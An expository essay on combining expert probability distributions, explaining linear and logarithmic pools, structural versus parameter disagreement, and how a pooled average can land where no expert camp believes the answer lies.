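# Pooling incompatible expert models: when the combined distribution is one that no expert holds

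## What does it mean to pool expert judgments?

Pooling expert judgments means combining the probabilities that several experts give for the same thing into a single probability or probability distribution. People do it when a decision depends on something the available data cannot settle, such as how hard an earthquake may shake a site, whether a new drug will work, or how likely it is that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The experts seldom agree, and the person consulting them usually needs one answer. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a meteorologist who advises the governor of Florida on a hurricane. Three weather models give chances of 10%, 25% and 70% for a direct hit on Miami. The meteorologist trusts them equally, and the governor wants a single number before deciding whether to evacuate the city.

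A formula can always combine the experts' estimates into one number, but interpreting that number is harder, especially when the experts disagree about how the underlying process works and not just about the size of the quantity they are estimating.

### What experts report

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or probability distributions from experts. For a yes-or-no event, such as a hurricane hitting Miami, each expert gives one probability. For a quantity that could take any value in a range, such as the height of a flood, each expert gives a probability distribution, which spreads the probability over that range.

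To get an expert's distribution, a facilitator usually asks for a few points on it and fits a curve to them. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026), a paper on software for clinical trials, gives the example of an expert who sees a 25% chance that fewer than 20% of patients will respond to a drug, a 60% chance that fewer than 35% will, and an 80% chance that fewer than half will. The software then finds the smooth curve that best matches those three answers.

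The answers depend a good deal on how the facilitator asks. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes a small experiment in which people on a training course imagined driving a customer to Heathrow, a trip of 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure not to exceed, and others a time they were "almost sure" not to exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. They apparently took "95%" to mean little more than "very likely", which is one reason elicitation needs a careful procedure.

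Statisticians call the fitted curve a density. Its height at any value shows how concentrated the expert's probability is around that value. The area under the curve between two values is the expert's probability that the quantity falls between them, and the total area is one.

The mean of a density is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability. A cardboard cut-out of the curve would balance there. The median is the value with half the probability on either side, and a peak is a value where the curve is higher than it is just to either side. In the bell-shaped normal distribution, the mean, the median and the single peak coincide. The standard deviation measures the width of this distribution, with about 95% of the probability lying within two standard deviations of the mean.

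A bimodal distribution has two peaks, and its mean can mislead because it may fall in the trough between them. If a restaurant fills up at one o'clock and again at seven, the mean arrival time may be four in the afternoon. That mean is correct, but it is a poor guide to staffing the kitchen because the restaurant is empty at four.

### The two standard rules

Both rules give each expert a weight, which is that expert's share of the pool, and the weights sum to one. Equal weights are the usual choice when there is no reason to trust one expert over another. Some procedures instead set the weights by testing the experts. O'Hagan explains that in Roger Cooke's protocol, experts also answer questions whose answers the facilitator already knows, and those who do well get larger weights.

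The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities or densities:

$$p(x) = \sum_i w_i \, p_i(x)$$

Here $p_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ assigns to the value $x$, and $w_i$ is that expert's weight. The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, rescaled so that it totals one:

$$p(x) \propto \prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}$$

The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' densities instead of adding them as the linear pool does. With two experts of equal weight, it takes the square root of the product of their densities at each value. The sign ∝ means "proportional to" and is needed because the raw products do not total one.

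Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), show why geometric pooling needs rescaling with an example of three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. The geometric mean of those probabilities is about 0.438, and that of the probabilities they give to the opposite outcome (80%, 40% and 30%) is about 0.458. The two means add up to only 0.896, so each must be divided by that total, which gives roughly 49% for eradication and 51% against. The linear pool gives 50% for each outcome without rescaling.

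For a yes-or-no event the logarithmic pool has a simpler form. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Dividing the pool's figure for "yes" by its figure for "no" cancels the rescaling factor and leaves

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

which is the geometric mean of odds.

Suppose two experts of equal weight give an event probabilities of 10% and 40%. The linear pool is (10% + 40%) / 2 = 25%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of their odds, 1/9 and 2/3, which is √(2/27), or about 0.272. These odds correspond to a probability of 0.272 / 1.272, or about 21%.

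Neyman points out that the same calculation averages the logarithms of the odds, which here are −2.20 and −0.41. On that scale, 10% is much further from an even chance than 40% is, so the pooled probability is below 25%.

The gap between the linear and logarithmic pools can be much larger than four percentage points. Neyman imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives it 0.04%, with 49.98% for each of the others. Another expert does the same with the second bed. Together they have nearly ruled out two beds, yet the linear pool gives the third bed only 49.98%. The logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%.

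*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the linear pool to a logical "or" and the logarithmic pool to a logical "and". The linear pool gives a value substantial probability if any expert with a fair weight finds it likely. For a value to have high probability in the logarithmic pool, every expert must give it some support. Linear pools of differing densities therefore often have several peaks, while logarithmic pools tend to be more concentrated.

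An advantage of the linear pool is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts give to that event. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) present a theorem showing that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and also preserve the experts' distribution when they all hold the same one.

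In a logarithmic pool, the probability of an event can depend on how the other outcomes are divided. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree on how the other 50% divides between heavy and light rain. Pooling over all three outcomes gives a chance of no rain just over 51%, a figure neither forecaster gave. Pooling over only "rain" and "no rain" gives 50%.

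People disagree about which rule is better, partly because they want different things from a pool. Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be defended as a fair representation of the experts' opinions but not as a way of tracking the evidence. To track the evidence, they prefer the logarithmic pool when the experts share the same information, and a rule that multiplies probabilities without averaging them when each expert has private information.

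Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, describe situations in which the weighted average is correct. Suppose that exactly one of several cases holds, that each expert's figure is the right probability for one case, and that the weights are the probabilities of the cases. Probability theory then requires the weighted average. They include uncertainty about which expert or model applies among these situations. This supports averaging over rival models, but only if each weight can be read as the probability that its model is the right one.

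Dietrich and List trace the linear rule to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, "or even Laplace". *Combining Probability Distributions*, by Genest and Zidek (1986), became the classic survey of the field, and Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler reviewed the methods for risk analysts in 1999.

### Why pool at all

The simplest reason to pool expert judgments is that a decision procedure often accepts only one input. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, starts with a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, consults several experts, and must combine their distributions into one to run a formal analysis. Elkin and Pettigrew add other uses, such as summarising a field for a policymaker or working out what a board of directors collectively believed when it made a decision, so that it can be held responsible.

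Pooling may also improve accuracy. If one forecaster errs on the high side and another on the low side, their average will be closer to the truth than at least one forecast, and often closer than both. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviews a large literature and concludes that combining forecasts can improve accuracy substantially and that simple methods often work about as well as complicated ones. The benefit depends on forecasters making different errors. Ten experts who rely on the same faulty record will make much the same mistake, and averaging won't remove it.

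The last reason to use a formula is practical: its result is much easier to audit than a figure reached in a long meeting. Anyone who has the experts' separate answers and the weights can check the result, or change a weight and see how much the result moves.

The main alternative to pooling by formula is a meeting. In what O'Hagan calls behavioural aggregation, the experts discuss the evidence and make a joint judgment, and the facilitator fits a distribution to it. Discussion lets experts correct one another and share what only some of them know. But juniors can defer to a senior colleague, forceful people can dominate quiet ones, and the effort to agree can leave the group overconfident. Pooling by formula avoids these problems if the experts never meet, but then they never hear each other's arguments. It also still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the formula. O'Hagan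 cites a result by the statistician Simon French that no fixed pooling rule can satisfy even two reasonable consistency requirements.

O'Hagan asks of both methods, "Whose probability distribution is this?" A distribution is supposed to express what somebody believes, but a pool made by formula is no individual's belief. He doubts that the outcome of a discussion is always a group's belief either, since it may be more of a compromise than a consensus. Dietrich and List draw the same distinction. Experts reach a consensus when they all take on the collective opinion as their own. In a compromise, which a formula can supply, they keep their personal opinions and adopt the collective one only when acting for the group.

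### Two camps and a flood

When experts' judgments are close together, O'Hagan's question may not trouble anyone much. In Penn's hypothetical cancer trial, one expert expects 30% of patients to respond, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and the other expects 42%, with a standard deviation of 10. Their equal-weight linear pool has a mean of 36%, which neither expert gave as their own mean but both considered quite possible.

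Suppose a town planning a flood wall asks its experts for the highest flood level it will ever face. The experts fall into two camps, each a group that shares a model and gives similar estimates. Camp A gives a normal distribution centered on 2 m, and camp B gives one centered on 8 m, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Camp A therefore puts about 95% of its probability between 1 and 3 m, and camp B puts about 95% between 7 and 9 m.

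Penn recommends measuring how much experts' distributions overlap before pooling them, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). He warns that when the overlap is low, pooling may hide a real disagreement that the analyst should report separately. The two camps' distributions have almost no overlap.

The town still has to choose a height for its wall. The midpoint of the two estimates is 5 m, but both camps are almost certain that the highest flood won't be close to that level. A 5 m wall would be much higher than necessary if camp A is right, and too low if camp B is right.

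## When do experts disagree about a number, and when about a model?

The flood example didn't say why the two camps differ. Perhaps both think the river floods when heavy rain overfills it, and they disagree about how heavy the rain can get. Or perhaps camp B thinks a glacial lake upstream could burst through its dam, and camp A's model has no lake. The experts' curves could look the same either way, but the town should respond differently. Better rainfall records would bring the camps closer if they disagree about rain, but would do little if they disagree about the lake, in which case somebody should inspect the dam.

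Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about a number, such as the heaviest possible rainfall, inside a model that is taken as given. Structural disagreement is about which model is right, including which factors matter, how they are linked, and what form the relation takes. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, complained that statisticians routinely allow for uncertainty about parameters but then pick a single best-fitting structure and treat it as known to be correct. The resulting range is usually too narrow.

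### Both kinds in one formula

Probability theory has a standard way to include both:

$$p(y) = \sum_M p(M) \int p(y \mid \theta, M)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

Here $y$ is the quantity of interest, $M$ is a model, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The term $p(y \mid \theta, M)$ is the model's forecast for fixed parameters, and $p(\theta \mid M)$ is the probability of each parameter value if the model is right. The integral averages the forecasts over all parameter values to account for parameter uncertainty. The sum is then a linear pool of these averaged forecasts, with each model weighted by $p(M)$, the probability that it is the right one. In Draper's version, every term also depends on the data seen so far.

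Draper also splits the variance (the standard deviation squared) into the average variance within the models and the variance between their means. In the flood example, each camp's variance is 0.5², or 0.25. The camps' means each lie 3 m from the midpoint, which adds 3², or 9. Disagreement between the camps therefore accounts for about 97% of the total variance of 9.25, and more precise work within either camp would barely reduce the total.

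### The same data and a hundredfold gap

Suppose a laboratory gives 1,000 rats a chemical at 50 units a day and another 1,000 rats 100 units a day. It counts 47 tumors in the lower-dose group and 100 in the higher-dose group. Rats that aren't given the chemical never get this tumor.

Two toxicologists read the results. One thinks every unit adds the same risk, so he draws a straight line from zero that rises 0.1 percentage points per unit. His line predicts 50 and 100 tumors. The other thinks the body repairs all damage up to a threshold of 10 units and the risk climbs steadily above it. Her curve predicts 44 and 100. Chance alone typically moves the lower count by about seven, so both curves fit.

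People in a nearby city take in 1 unit a day. Their risk is 1 in 1,000 if the straight-line model is right and zero if the threshold model is right. The second toxicologist isn't quite sure of her threshold model and gives the straight line a 1% chance, so she puts the risk at 1 in 100,000. In a city of a million people, the first toxicologist expects 1,000 tumors and she expects 10. They have the same data and neither has made an arithmetic mistake, so the whole gap comes from the shape each of them assumes below the lowest dose tested.

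Draper lists the shape of a dose-response curve among the assumptions that usually stay uncertain even in a controlled experiment. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. The night before, engineers and managers had discussed whether cold would make the O-rings more likely to fail. The forecast for the launch was 31 °F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had been below 53 °F.

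Draper fitted six models to the records of those flights. Three use slightly different S-shaped curves to relate temperature to seal erosion. Two add a term to one of those curves, and in the last, temperature has no effect. He started with equal weights and updated them by how well each model fitted the data.

| Model | Mean estimate of the chance that a joint's seal erodes at 31 °F | Weight after the data |
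|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve | 97% | 28% |
| Logit curve | 90% | 29% |
| Probit curve | 85% | 30% |
| Logit curve with test pressure added | 88% | 6% |
| Logit curve with temperature squared added | 54% | 6% |
| No effect of temperature | 5% | 0.5% |

Except for the no-effect model's flat line, the fitted curves nearly coincide over the temperatures at which shuttles had flown. They diverge only at colder temperatures, for which a decision was needed but nobody had data. The records were strong evidence against the no-effect model, which some of the people involved in the launch decision had favored, but they hardly distinguished among the top three models.

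The weighted average is 88%, and about 30% of its variance comes from differences between the models. John Pratt, a Harvard statistician who commented on the paper, thought a look at the raw plot was enough. In his view, it showed almost nothing about 31 °F except that the chance of erosion was at least about 10%, assuming cold never lowers that chance.

### What a weight on a model assumes

For $p(M)$ to be a probability, the listed models must be mutually exclusive, and one of them must be true. Neither condition is easy to meet.

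John Tukey, another commentator on Draper's paper, showed how overlapping models can distort an average. Suppose one model gives a wide range for the answer and several others, all reasonable given the data, give narrow ones. The averaged range is tighter with twelve narrow models than with three, even though nobody has learned anything new about the world. Tukey preferred to use the most cautious model consistent with the data. Draper answered that an analyst should drop near-duplicates or make them share one weight. That works for equations, which the analyst can compare, but it's harder with experts, because twelve who learned the same model from the same teacher may seem to hold independent opinions.

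The other condition fails when the true model isn't on the list. In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith call a setting M-closed if one of the listed models is true but we don't know which. In an M-open setting, none of the listed models is true and nobody can write down the one that is. Most real disputes between experts are probably closer to M-open.

Making the list longer doesn't solve this. Draper notes that a general model of ten yes-or-no results has more than 1,000 dimensions, far more than ten results could determine. Any practical list therefore gives zero probability to nearly every possible model, and no data can raise a probability that starts at zero. An analyst could reserve some probability for "other" models, but would have to decide how much, and what those models predict. Draper asks how much probability a forecaster in the late 1960s should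 have put on something like the 1973 oil embargo, and concludes that the problem has no solution.

Collecting more data does not solve this problem either. In the same discussion, David Spiegelhalter recalled a 1966 theorem by Robert Berk showing that, as data accumulate, nearly all the weight moves to the listed model closest to the truth, even if that model is false. A weight of 99% may therefore mean only that the other listed models are worse.

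Draper's oil-price example shows how far off a forecast can be when it considers only a short list of possibilities. In 1980 a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford ran ten leading models of the oil market. Under the group's main scenario, the ten models, equally weighted, implied a 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper redid the forecast with all twelve of the group's scenarios, each with its own weight, and allowed for errors in the models' predictions. The 90% range widened to between $20 and $92. He considers this a large improvement because the forecast no longer ruled out $13. The actual price was still below the new distribution's first percentile, which was $14.

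One way to avoid weighting a list of models is to keep a single model and judge how far its output may be from the truth. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012) call this a discrepancy approach in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*. It still requires somebody to supply a probability distribution, but over the model's error. Millner, Calel and colleagues raise a more basic doubt in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*. They question whether subjective probabilities can capture what climate scientists know, as standard elicitation assumes. An expert who knows that every available model has flaws may have no $p(M)$ to report.

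### Should anyone combine judgments across rival models?

Some specialists in elicitation think the analyst should often keep such judgments separate. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a report led by the engineer Granger Morgan for the US Climate Change Science Program, explains why. It cites a 1996 paper by the physicist David Keith, "When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?"

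The number of experts who hold a model is weak evidence that it is true, because one expert, perhaps the one with the oddest view, may have the physics right while all the others are wrong. A pollster who draws a random sample can expect the average to approach the true population value as the sample grows, but a panel of experts isn't a random sample. CCSP therefore advises analysts to work through the decision separately with each expert's judgment. Sometimes a deep disagreement makes little difference to the choice, but when it does matter, the decision maker ought to know that before seeing an average.

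In a 2001 elicitation, which CCSP reproduces, Morgan and two colleagues asked forest experts how the amount of living matter in forests would change in a climate with doubled carbon dioxide. In several cases the experts disagreed about whether the stock of carbon would rise or fall. An average could hide this disagreement, because the mean of large gains and large losses can be close to zero, and a reader might take that for a forecast of little change.

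The same advice appears outside climate science. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, treats large differences between experts as potentially useful because they may reveal different schools of thought. It suggests testing how each view affects the assessment instead of merging them. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, lists uncertainty about a model's functional form and when to combine judgments among the key issues in planning an elicitation.

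The opposing argument is that somebody has to act. David Cox and Draper argued about this over a 1988 British report on the spread of AIDS, written by a group Cox had chaired. The report showed forecasts from 11 models and discussed their strengths and limits over two pages, but gave them no weights. Cox defended this, asking where the models' prior probabilities would have come from. He suspected that adding them would have given the report "an air of bogus quantification".

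Draper replied that a government has one budget, so money spent on unneeded AIDS wards is taken from other patients. Planners therefore have to hedge between the forecasts, and hedging well requires weights. If the statistician refuses to supply them, the planners will use their intuition and may do worse. He also pointed out that the government could hedge without building for the average forecast. It could put up buildings that convert to other uses, then revisit the plan in a few years, when some of the models had failed.

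That last suggestion is the best thing in the exchange, and it partly supports both men. A planner can see the value of a convertible building only if the separate forecasts are still visible. Draper himself says that readers should at least get each model's distribution and weight alongside the combined result. Work on combining has also continued in climate science, where *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) offers a framework for combining several experts' subjective judgments, on the grounds that any estimate of this quantity involves subjective decisions anyway.

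### What the climate scientists said

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1995 Morgan and Keith published the results of interviews with 16 leading US climate scientists about this and related quantities.

According to CCSP, detailed climate elicitations of this type usually take place face to face in the expert's office, with reference books at hand. The interviewer first asks for the highest and lowest possible values, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The interviewer then names a slightly more extreme value and asks how it could come about. If the expert can think of a way, the interviewer invites them to widen the range. The expert fills in the rest of the distribution only after this.

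All but one of the 16 scientists gave distributions for climate sensitivity that largely agreed. Keith and Morgan had this kind of exception in mind when they warned against combining experts' distributions. An equal-weight linear pool gives the dissenter a weight of about 6%. That weight depends on whom the interviewers invited, and would have been 10% on a panel of ten, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that the dissenter is right.

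The other 15 may have agreed less than it seems. Morgan and Keith also asked about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, a closely related quantity, and the answers were much more spread out. CCSP remarks that scientists had discussed climate sensitivity widely. Many of the 15 may have known the usual figure and accepted it while holding different ideas about how the climate produces it. If so, an analyst who asked only about climate sensitivity would have found one large camp and missed the divisions inside it.

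### Is structure just one more parameter?

Pratt objected to the distinction itself, arguing that structural uncertainty differs from parameter uncertainty "only in analytical form, not in kind or principle", and Draper agreed.

The two toxicologists' models are both cases of a single model in which risk is zero up to a threshold $\tau$ and rises in a straight line after that. Her model has $\tau = 10$ and his has $\tau = 0$, so their dispute about models can be restated as a dispute about one number. Statisticians often combine models this way. Draper describes how George Box and George Tiao did so in 1962 when they reanalyzed Darwin's measurements of plant heights. They added a parameter that changes the error distribution smoothly from flat through normal to sharply peaked, instead of assuming that the errors were normal.

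This is mathematically correct, and it can be an improvement because it allows for all the thresholds between 0 and 10 that neither toxicologist had considered. But the disagreement remains, and $\tau$ doesn't behave like an ordinary parameter. He puts all his probability on $\tau = 0$, while she puts nearly all of hers on 10 and 1% on zero. Pooling the two gives a distribution with two separate lumps, as it did with the flood forecasts. The rat data also provide little information about $\tau$, although they allow a fairly precise estimate of the risk at 100 units.

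Other parameters can change their meaning too. Alan Gelfand and Bani Mallick, also commenting on Draper's paper, noted that a parameter can only be interpreted within a given structure. The slope of his line is the risk added by every unit, while the slope of hers is the risk added by each unit above the threshold, so the average of the two would have no clear meaning. Averaging the predicted tumors does make sense, because a tumor is the same thing in both models. Some choices don't lie on any natural scale. An analyst can code whether a glacial lake is upstream of the town as 0 or 1, but no location of the lake corresponds to 0.5.

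So Pratt is right that one formula covers both cases, but in practice it matters whether the experts' views spread around a common middle or form separate clusters that we can't choose between using the available data.

### Signs of structural disagreement in the answers

Often the analyst has to infer the kind of disagreement from the experts' answers alone. Clusters are the easiest sign to spot. CCSP cites a 1994 survey by the economist William Nordhaus on the damage climate change would do, in which social scientists and natural scientists gave systematically different answers. When clusters match differences in training, the experts are probably using different models. But clusters can also arise because experts understood the question differently. CCSP found that in past elicitations, differing interpretations sometimes produced as much uncertainty as the method of eliciting the distributions,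 or more, so they are worth ruling out first.

Asking each expert several questions helps to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. The toxicologist who believes in a threshold will give low figures for the risk at 1 unit, the risk at 5 units, and the tumors that a stricter limit would prevent. Her answers are all low because they come from one model. If the experts differed only about separate parameters, someone who gave a high figure for one question might well give a low figure for the next. Consistently high or low answers don't prove that the experts hold different models, since some experts are systematically optimistic or pessimistic, as the river study warns. A better test is a question on which the two models predict the opposite order, so that the expert who usually gives the lower figure should give the higher one. General optimism or pessimism would not produce that reversal.

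Another sign that experts disagree about a model is that their estimates stay apart after they all see the same new evidence. Suppose the threshold is 2 units instead of 10. The two curves then differ at 50 units by about one tumor per 1,000 rats. Even if the laboratory knew the exact risk at 100 units, it would need to test roughly 180,000 rats at 50 units before the difference was twice the size of the chance variation. Ordinary studies at high doses could go on for decades without settling the disagreement.

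A formula that weights models by how well they fit the data can hide disagreement between them. Michael Lavine, who had analyzed the Challenger data, imagined many more shuttle flights, all above 53 °F. Nearly all the weight would go to the model that best fitted those flights, and the calculation would give a near-certain answer about 31 °F, although none of the flights had been in the cold. Draper accepted the point but attributed the problem to the fixed list of models, which he thought should become finer as data accumulate. If experts still disagree after all those flights, their disagreement may represent the uncertainty better than the formula's result does.

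Finally, the analyst can ask what would change each expert's mind. Experts who disagree about a parameter tend to name the same measurement, because they agree on what it would tell them. Those who disagree about a model may name different evidence. An expert who believes in the straight line might want proof that cells completely repair the damage from small doses, while one who believes in the threshold might be persuaded by evidence that a single unrepaired DNA break can start a tumor. Morgan and Keith used a formal version of this question in their climate interviews, asking experts how their probabilities might shift after future research. CCSP reports that most people find such distributions hard to think about, so the plain question is probably better to start with.

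## How does a linear pool give an average that neither camp believes?

Suppose the town's analyst asks the flood experts what would change their minds and learns that their dispute is about the glacial lake. Inspecting the lake's dam will take two summers, but the council wants a forecast now, so the analyst weights each camp's curve by one half and adds them.

The pooled distribution has peaks at 2 m and 8 m, each half as tall as the curve it came from, and its mean is 5 m. Almost none of its probability lies near that mean. The range from 4 m to 6 m starts four standard deviations above camp A's mean, and only about 0.00003 of a normal distribution lies above that point. Camp B's curve is the mirror image of camp A's, so both camps give the range the same probability. The pool averages the two, so it also gives the range a probability of about 0.00003, or 1 chance in 30,000.

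The linear pool gives the middle range the same low probability that both camps give it, but the pool's mean falls in that range.

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that for a large family of distance measures, no distribution has a smaller average distance to the experts' distributions than the linear pool. In that sense, the pool's full curve is faithful to the experts. One of these measures takes the average gap between a random draw from one curve and a random draw from the other, then subtracts half the average gap between two random draws from the same curve, for each of the two curves. By this measure, the linear pool is 1.36 m from each flood camp, while a single bell curve centered on 5 m, with the camps' own standard deviation, is 2.44 m from each.

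### What the 97% means

Disagreement between the camps supplies 9 of the pool's variance of 9.25, or 97%. In general, for two camps with weights $w$ and $1-w$, means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, and standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$,

$$\text{variance} = w\sigma_A^2 + (1-w)\sigma_B^2 + w(1-w)(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2$$

The last term is the variance due to disagreement between the camps. If an inspection showed which camp was right, that term would vanish and the variance would fall to 0.25. When disagreement makes up a large share of the variance, that is a good reason to spend the research money on the dam.

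A reader can't tell from the pool's mean, variance and 97% share how many camps there are. Imagine a large panel whose best guesses follow a bell curve around 5 m with a standard deviation of 3 m, while each expert's own standard deviation is 0.5 m. Their pool matches the two camps' pool on all three figures, but it has one peak, at 5 m, and gives the range from 4 m to 6 m a probability of about 26%.

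Shares near 97% are probably unusual in routine forecasting. Krüger pooled two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from a statistical model. For the current quarter, disagreement made up 7% of the pool's uncertainty on average, but it reached 47% during the financial crisis in the last quarter of 2008 and 52% when the pandemic hit in the second quarter of 2020. He used a two-variable version of the distance measure above, which would put the flood camps' share at 83%. In both crises the survey respondents correctly predicted lower inflation because they knew recent news that the model didn't include. Pooling therefore moved the mean away from the better forecast when the disagreement was most informative.

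### When two camps make two peaks

A pool of two camps' distributions can have a single peak. An equally weighted pool of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. This condition goes back at least to 1904, and Schilling, Watkins and Watkins give a simple proof of it in *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (2002).

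The proof depends on how the two curves bend at the point halfway between their means. A normal curve bends downward like a dome within one standard deviation of its mean, and bends upward further out. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upward at the halfway point, so their sum does too and has a dip there. If the means are closer, both curves bend downward at the halfway point, and their sum has its single peak there.

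The combined heights of young American men and women have a single peak, although textbooks often use them to illustrate a bimodal distribution. Men averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations a little under 3 inches. The gap of 5.2 inches is less than two standard deviations, which is too small to produce two peaks. When the groups have unequal weights, the gap usually has to be wider. With a 30–70 split and equal standard deviations, the means must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart for two peaks to appear.

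The flood camps are 12 standard deviations apart, and their pool would keep two peaks unless each camp's standard deviation grew to 3 m. The two experts in Penn's cancer trial expected response rates of 30% and 42%, but their pool would have two peaks only if those estimates were about 21 percentage points apart. Their pooled curve has a single peak, so it would not show whether they held rival models of the drug. An analyst looking for camps should plot each expert's curve as well as the pooled one.

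### How a summary removes the camps

Even when the pool has two peaks, a short report can omit them. In the flood example, the usual 90% interval, which leaves out 5% at each end, runs from 1.4 m to 8.6 m. A council member who reads "5 m, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 8.6" will naturally picture a single peak with 5 m as the most likely value.

A better summary is the shortest set of values that contains 90% of the probability. Here that set consists of two ranges, 1.2 to 2.8 m and 7.2 to 8.8 m. Together they are less than half as long as the single interval, and they exclude the values between them.

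A forecast for a yes-or-no event is a single probability rather than a curve. Suppose the council asks whether the highest flood will overtop a 5 m wall. Camp A puts the chance at about one in a billion, and camp B is equally sure that it will happen. The linear pool gives 50%. Two experts who each answered 50% because they had no idea would produce the same result.

The variance doesn't distinguish the two cases either. For an event with probability $p$ it is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 in both. In the first case all of it comes from disagreement between the experts, and in the second all of it comes from each expert's own uncertainty, but you need their separate answers to tell which.

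Neither camp has much reason to adopt the 50% as its own belief. In *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (2020), Romeijn asks when a person who learns a peer's probability should move to a weighted average of the two. One requirement is that, before learning the peer's probability, she expects it to equal her own on average. That is reasonable for two people who have read different parts of the same evidence. But a member of camp A, whose own probability is near zero, already expects camp B's to be near 100%, so she learns nothing new from hearing it and has no reason to move halfway.

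### Why the median is no refuge

When experts split into two camps, the median is less stable than the mean. This reverses the usual case, in which analysts who distrust a mean often prefer the median because a single extreme answer can move the mean a long way but hardly moves the median.

| Weight on camp A | Mean of the pool | Median of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 experts (54.5%) | 4.7 m | 2.7 m |
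| 51% | 4.9 m | 3.0 m |
| 50% | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 49% | 5.1 m | 7.0 m |
| 5 of 11 experts (45.5%) | 5.3 m | 7.3 m |

When camp A has 51% of the weight, nearly all of the probability below the median comes from camp A's curve, and the median is at about that curve's 98th percentile, 3.0 m. When camp A has 49%, its whole curve makes up slightly less than half the total probability. The last 1% has to come from the bottom of camp B's curve, which has very little probability below about 7 m. Because there is almost no probability between the peaks, a shift of two percentage points in the weights moves the median by about 4 m.

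The make-up of the panel then decides the answer. Suppose the town invites eleven experts, six of them from camp A, and weights them equally. If one of the six falls ill and a colleague from camp B steps in, the median goes from 2.7 m to 7.3 m, although nobody has learned anything about the dam. The mean moves by only half a meter, but that is little reason to prefer it, because it stays in the trough between the two camps, where neither believes the answer lies.

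A related method takes the median of the experts' curves instead of the median of their pool. At every flood level, the analyst lists each expert's probability that the flood will stay below it and keeps the middle figure. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, include this among the standard options when there are many forecasts. If the members of each flood camp give identical curves and the panel is split six to five, the median is the majority's curve. Six experts hold that forecast, but it leaves out the other camp's view, although that camp has only one fewer member.

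### Why pools of good forecasters are too wide

Linear pools have another known flaw, which appears even when every expert is well calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match long-run frequencies, so that outcomes fall below the forecaster's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below the median half the time, and so on. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, showed that a linear pool of different, well-calibrated distributions is less well calibrated than its components. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved a similar result for yes-or-no events.

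Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters have separate instruments that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% or 20%, and each is well calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%, but it rains on 94% of those days. The average is too low because averaging doesn't account for two independent signs of rain being stronger evidence than one.

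For full distributions, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, give a short general proof. After each outcome, record how much of expert $i$'s probability lay below it, and call this $z_i$. If the expert is well calibrated, $z_i$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many forecasts, and its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. The same record for the linear pool is just the weighted average of the experts' records, so its variance is

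$$\operatorname{var}\Big(\sum_i w_i z_i\Big) = \sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j \operatorname{cov}(z_i,z_j) \le \frac{1}{12}$$

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much two experts' records rise and fall together and can't exceed 1/12. The two sides are equal only if all the records always coincide, which requires the experts to give the same forecasts. Otherwise the pool's records bunch around one half. The pooled distribution is then too wide, because outcomes land near its middle too often and in its tails too rarely.

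Krüger calculates how much a linear pool overstates its own error when the quantity being forecast is the sum of three hidden parts plus noise, and each of three forecasters sees one part. The forecasters' stated variance averages 3.5, correctly matching their average squared error. Pooling raises the stated variance by 0.67, to 4.17, because the forecasts differ. It lowers the squared error of the mean forecast by the same amount, to 2.83, because the forecasters' errors partly cancel. The pool therefore overstates its squared error by 1.33.

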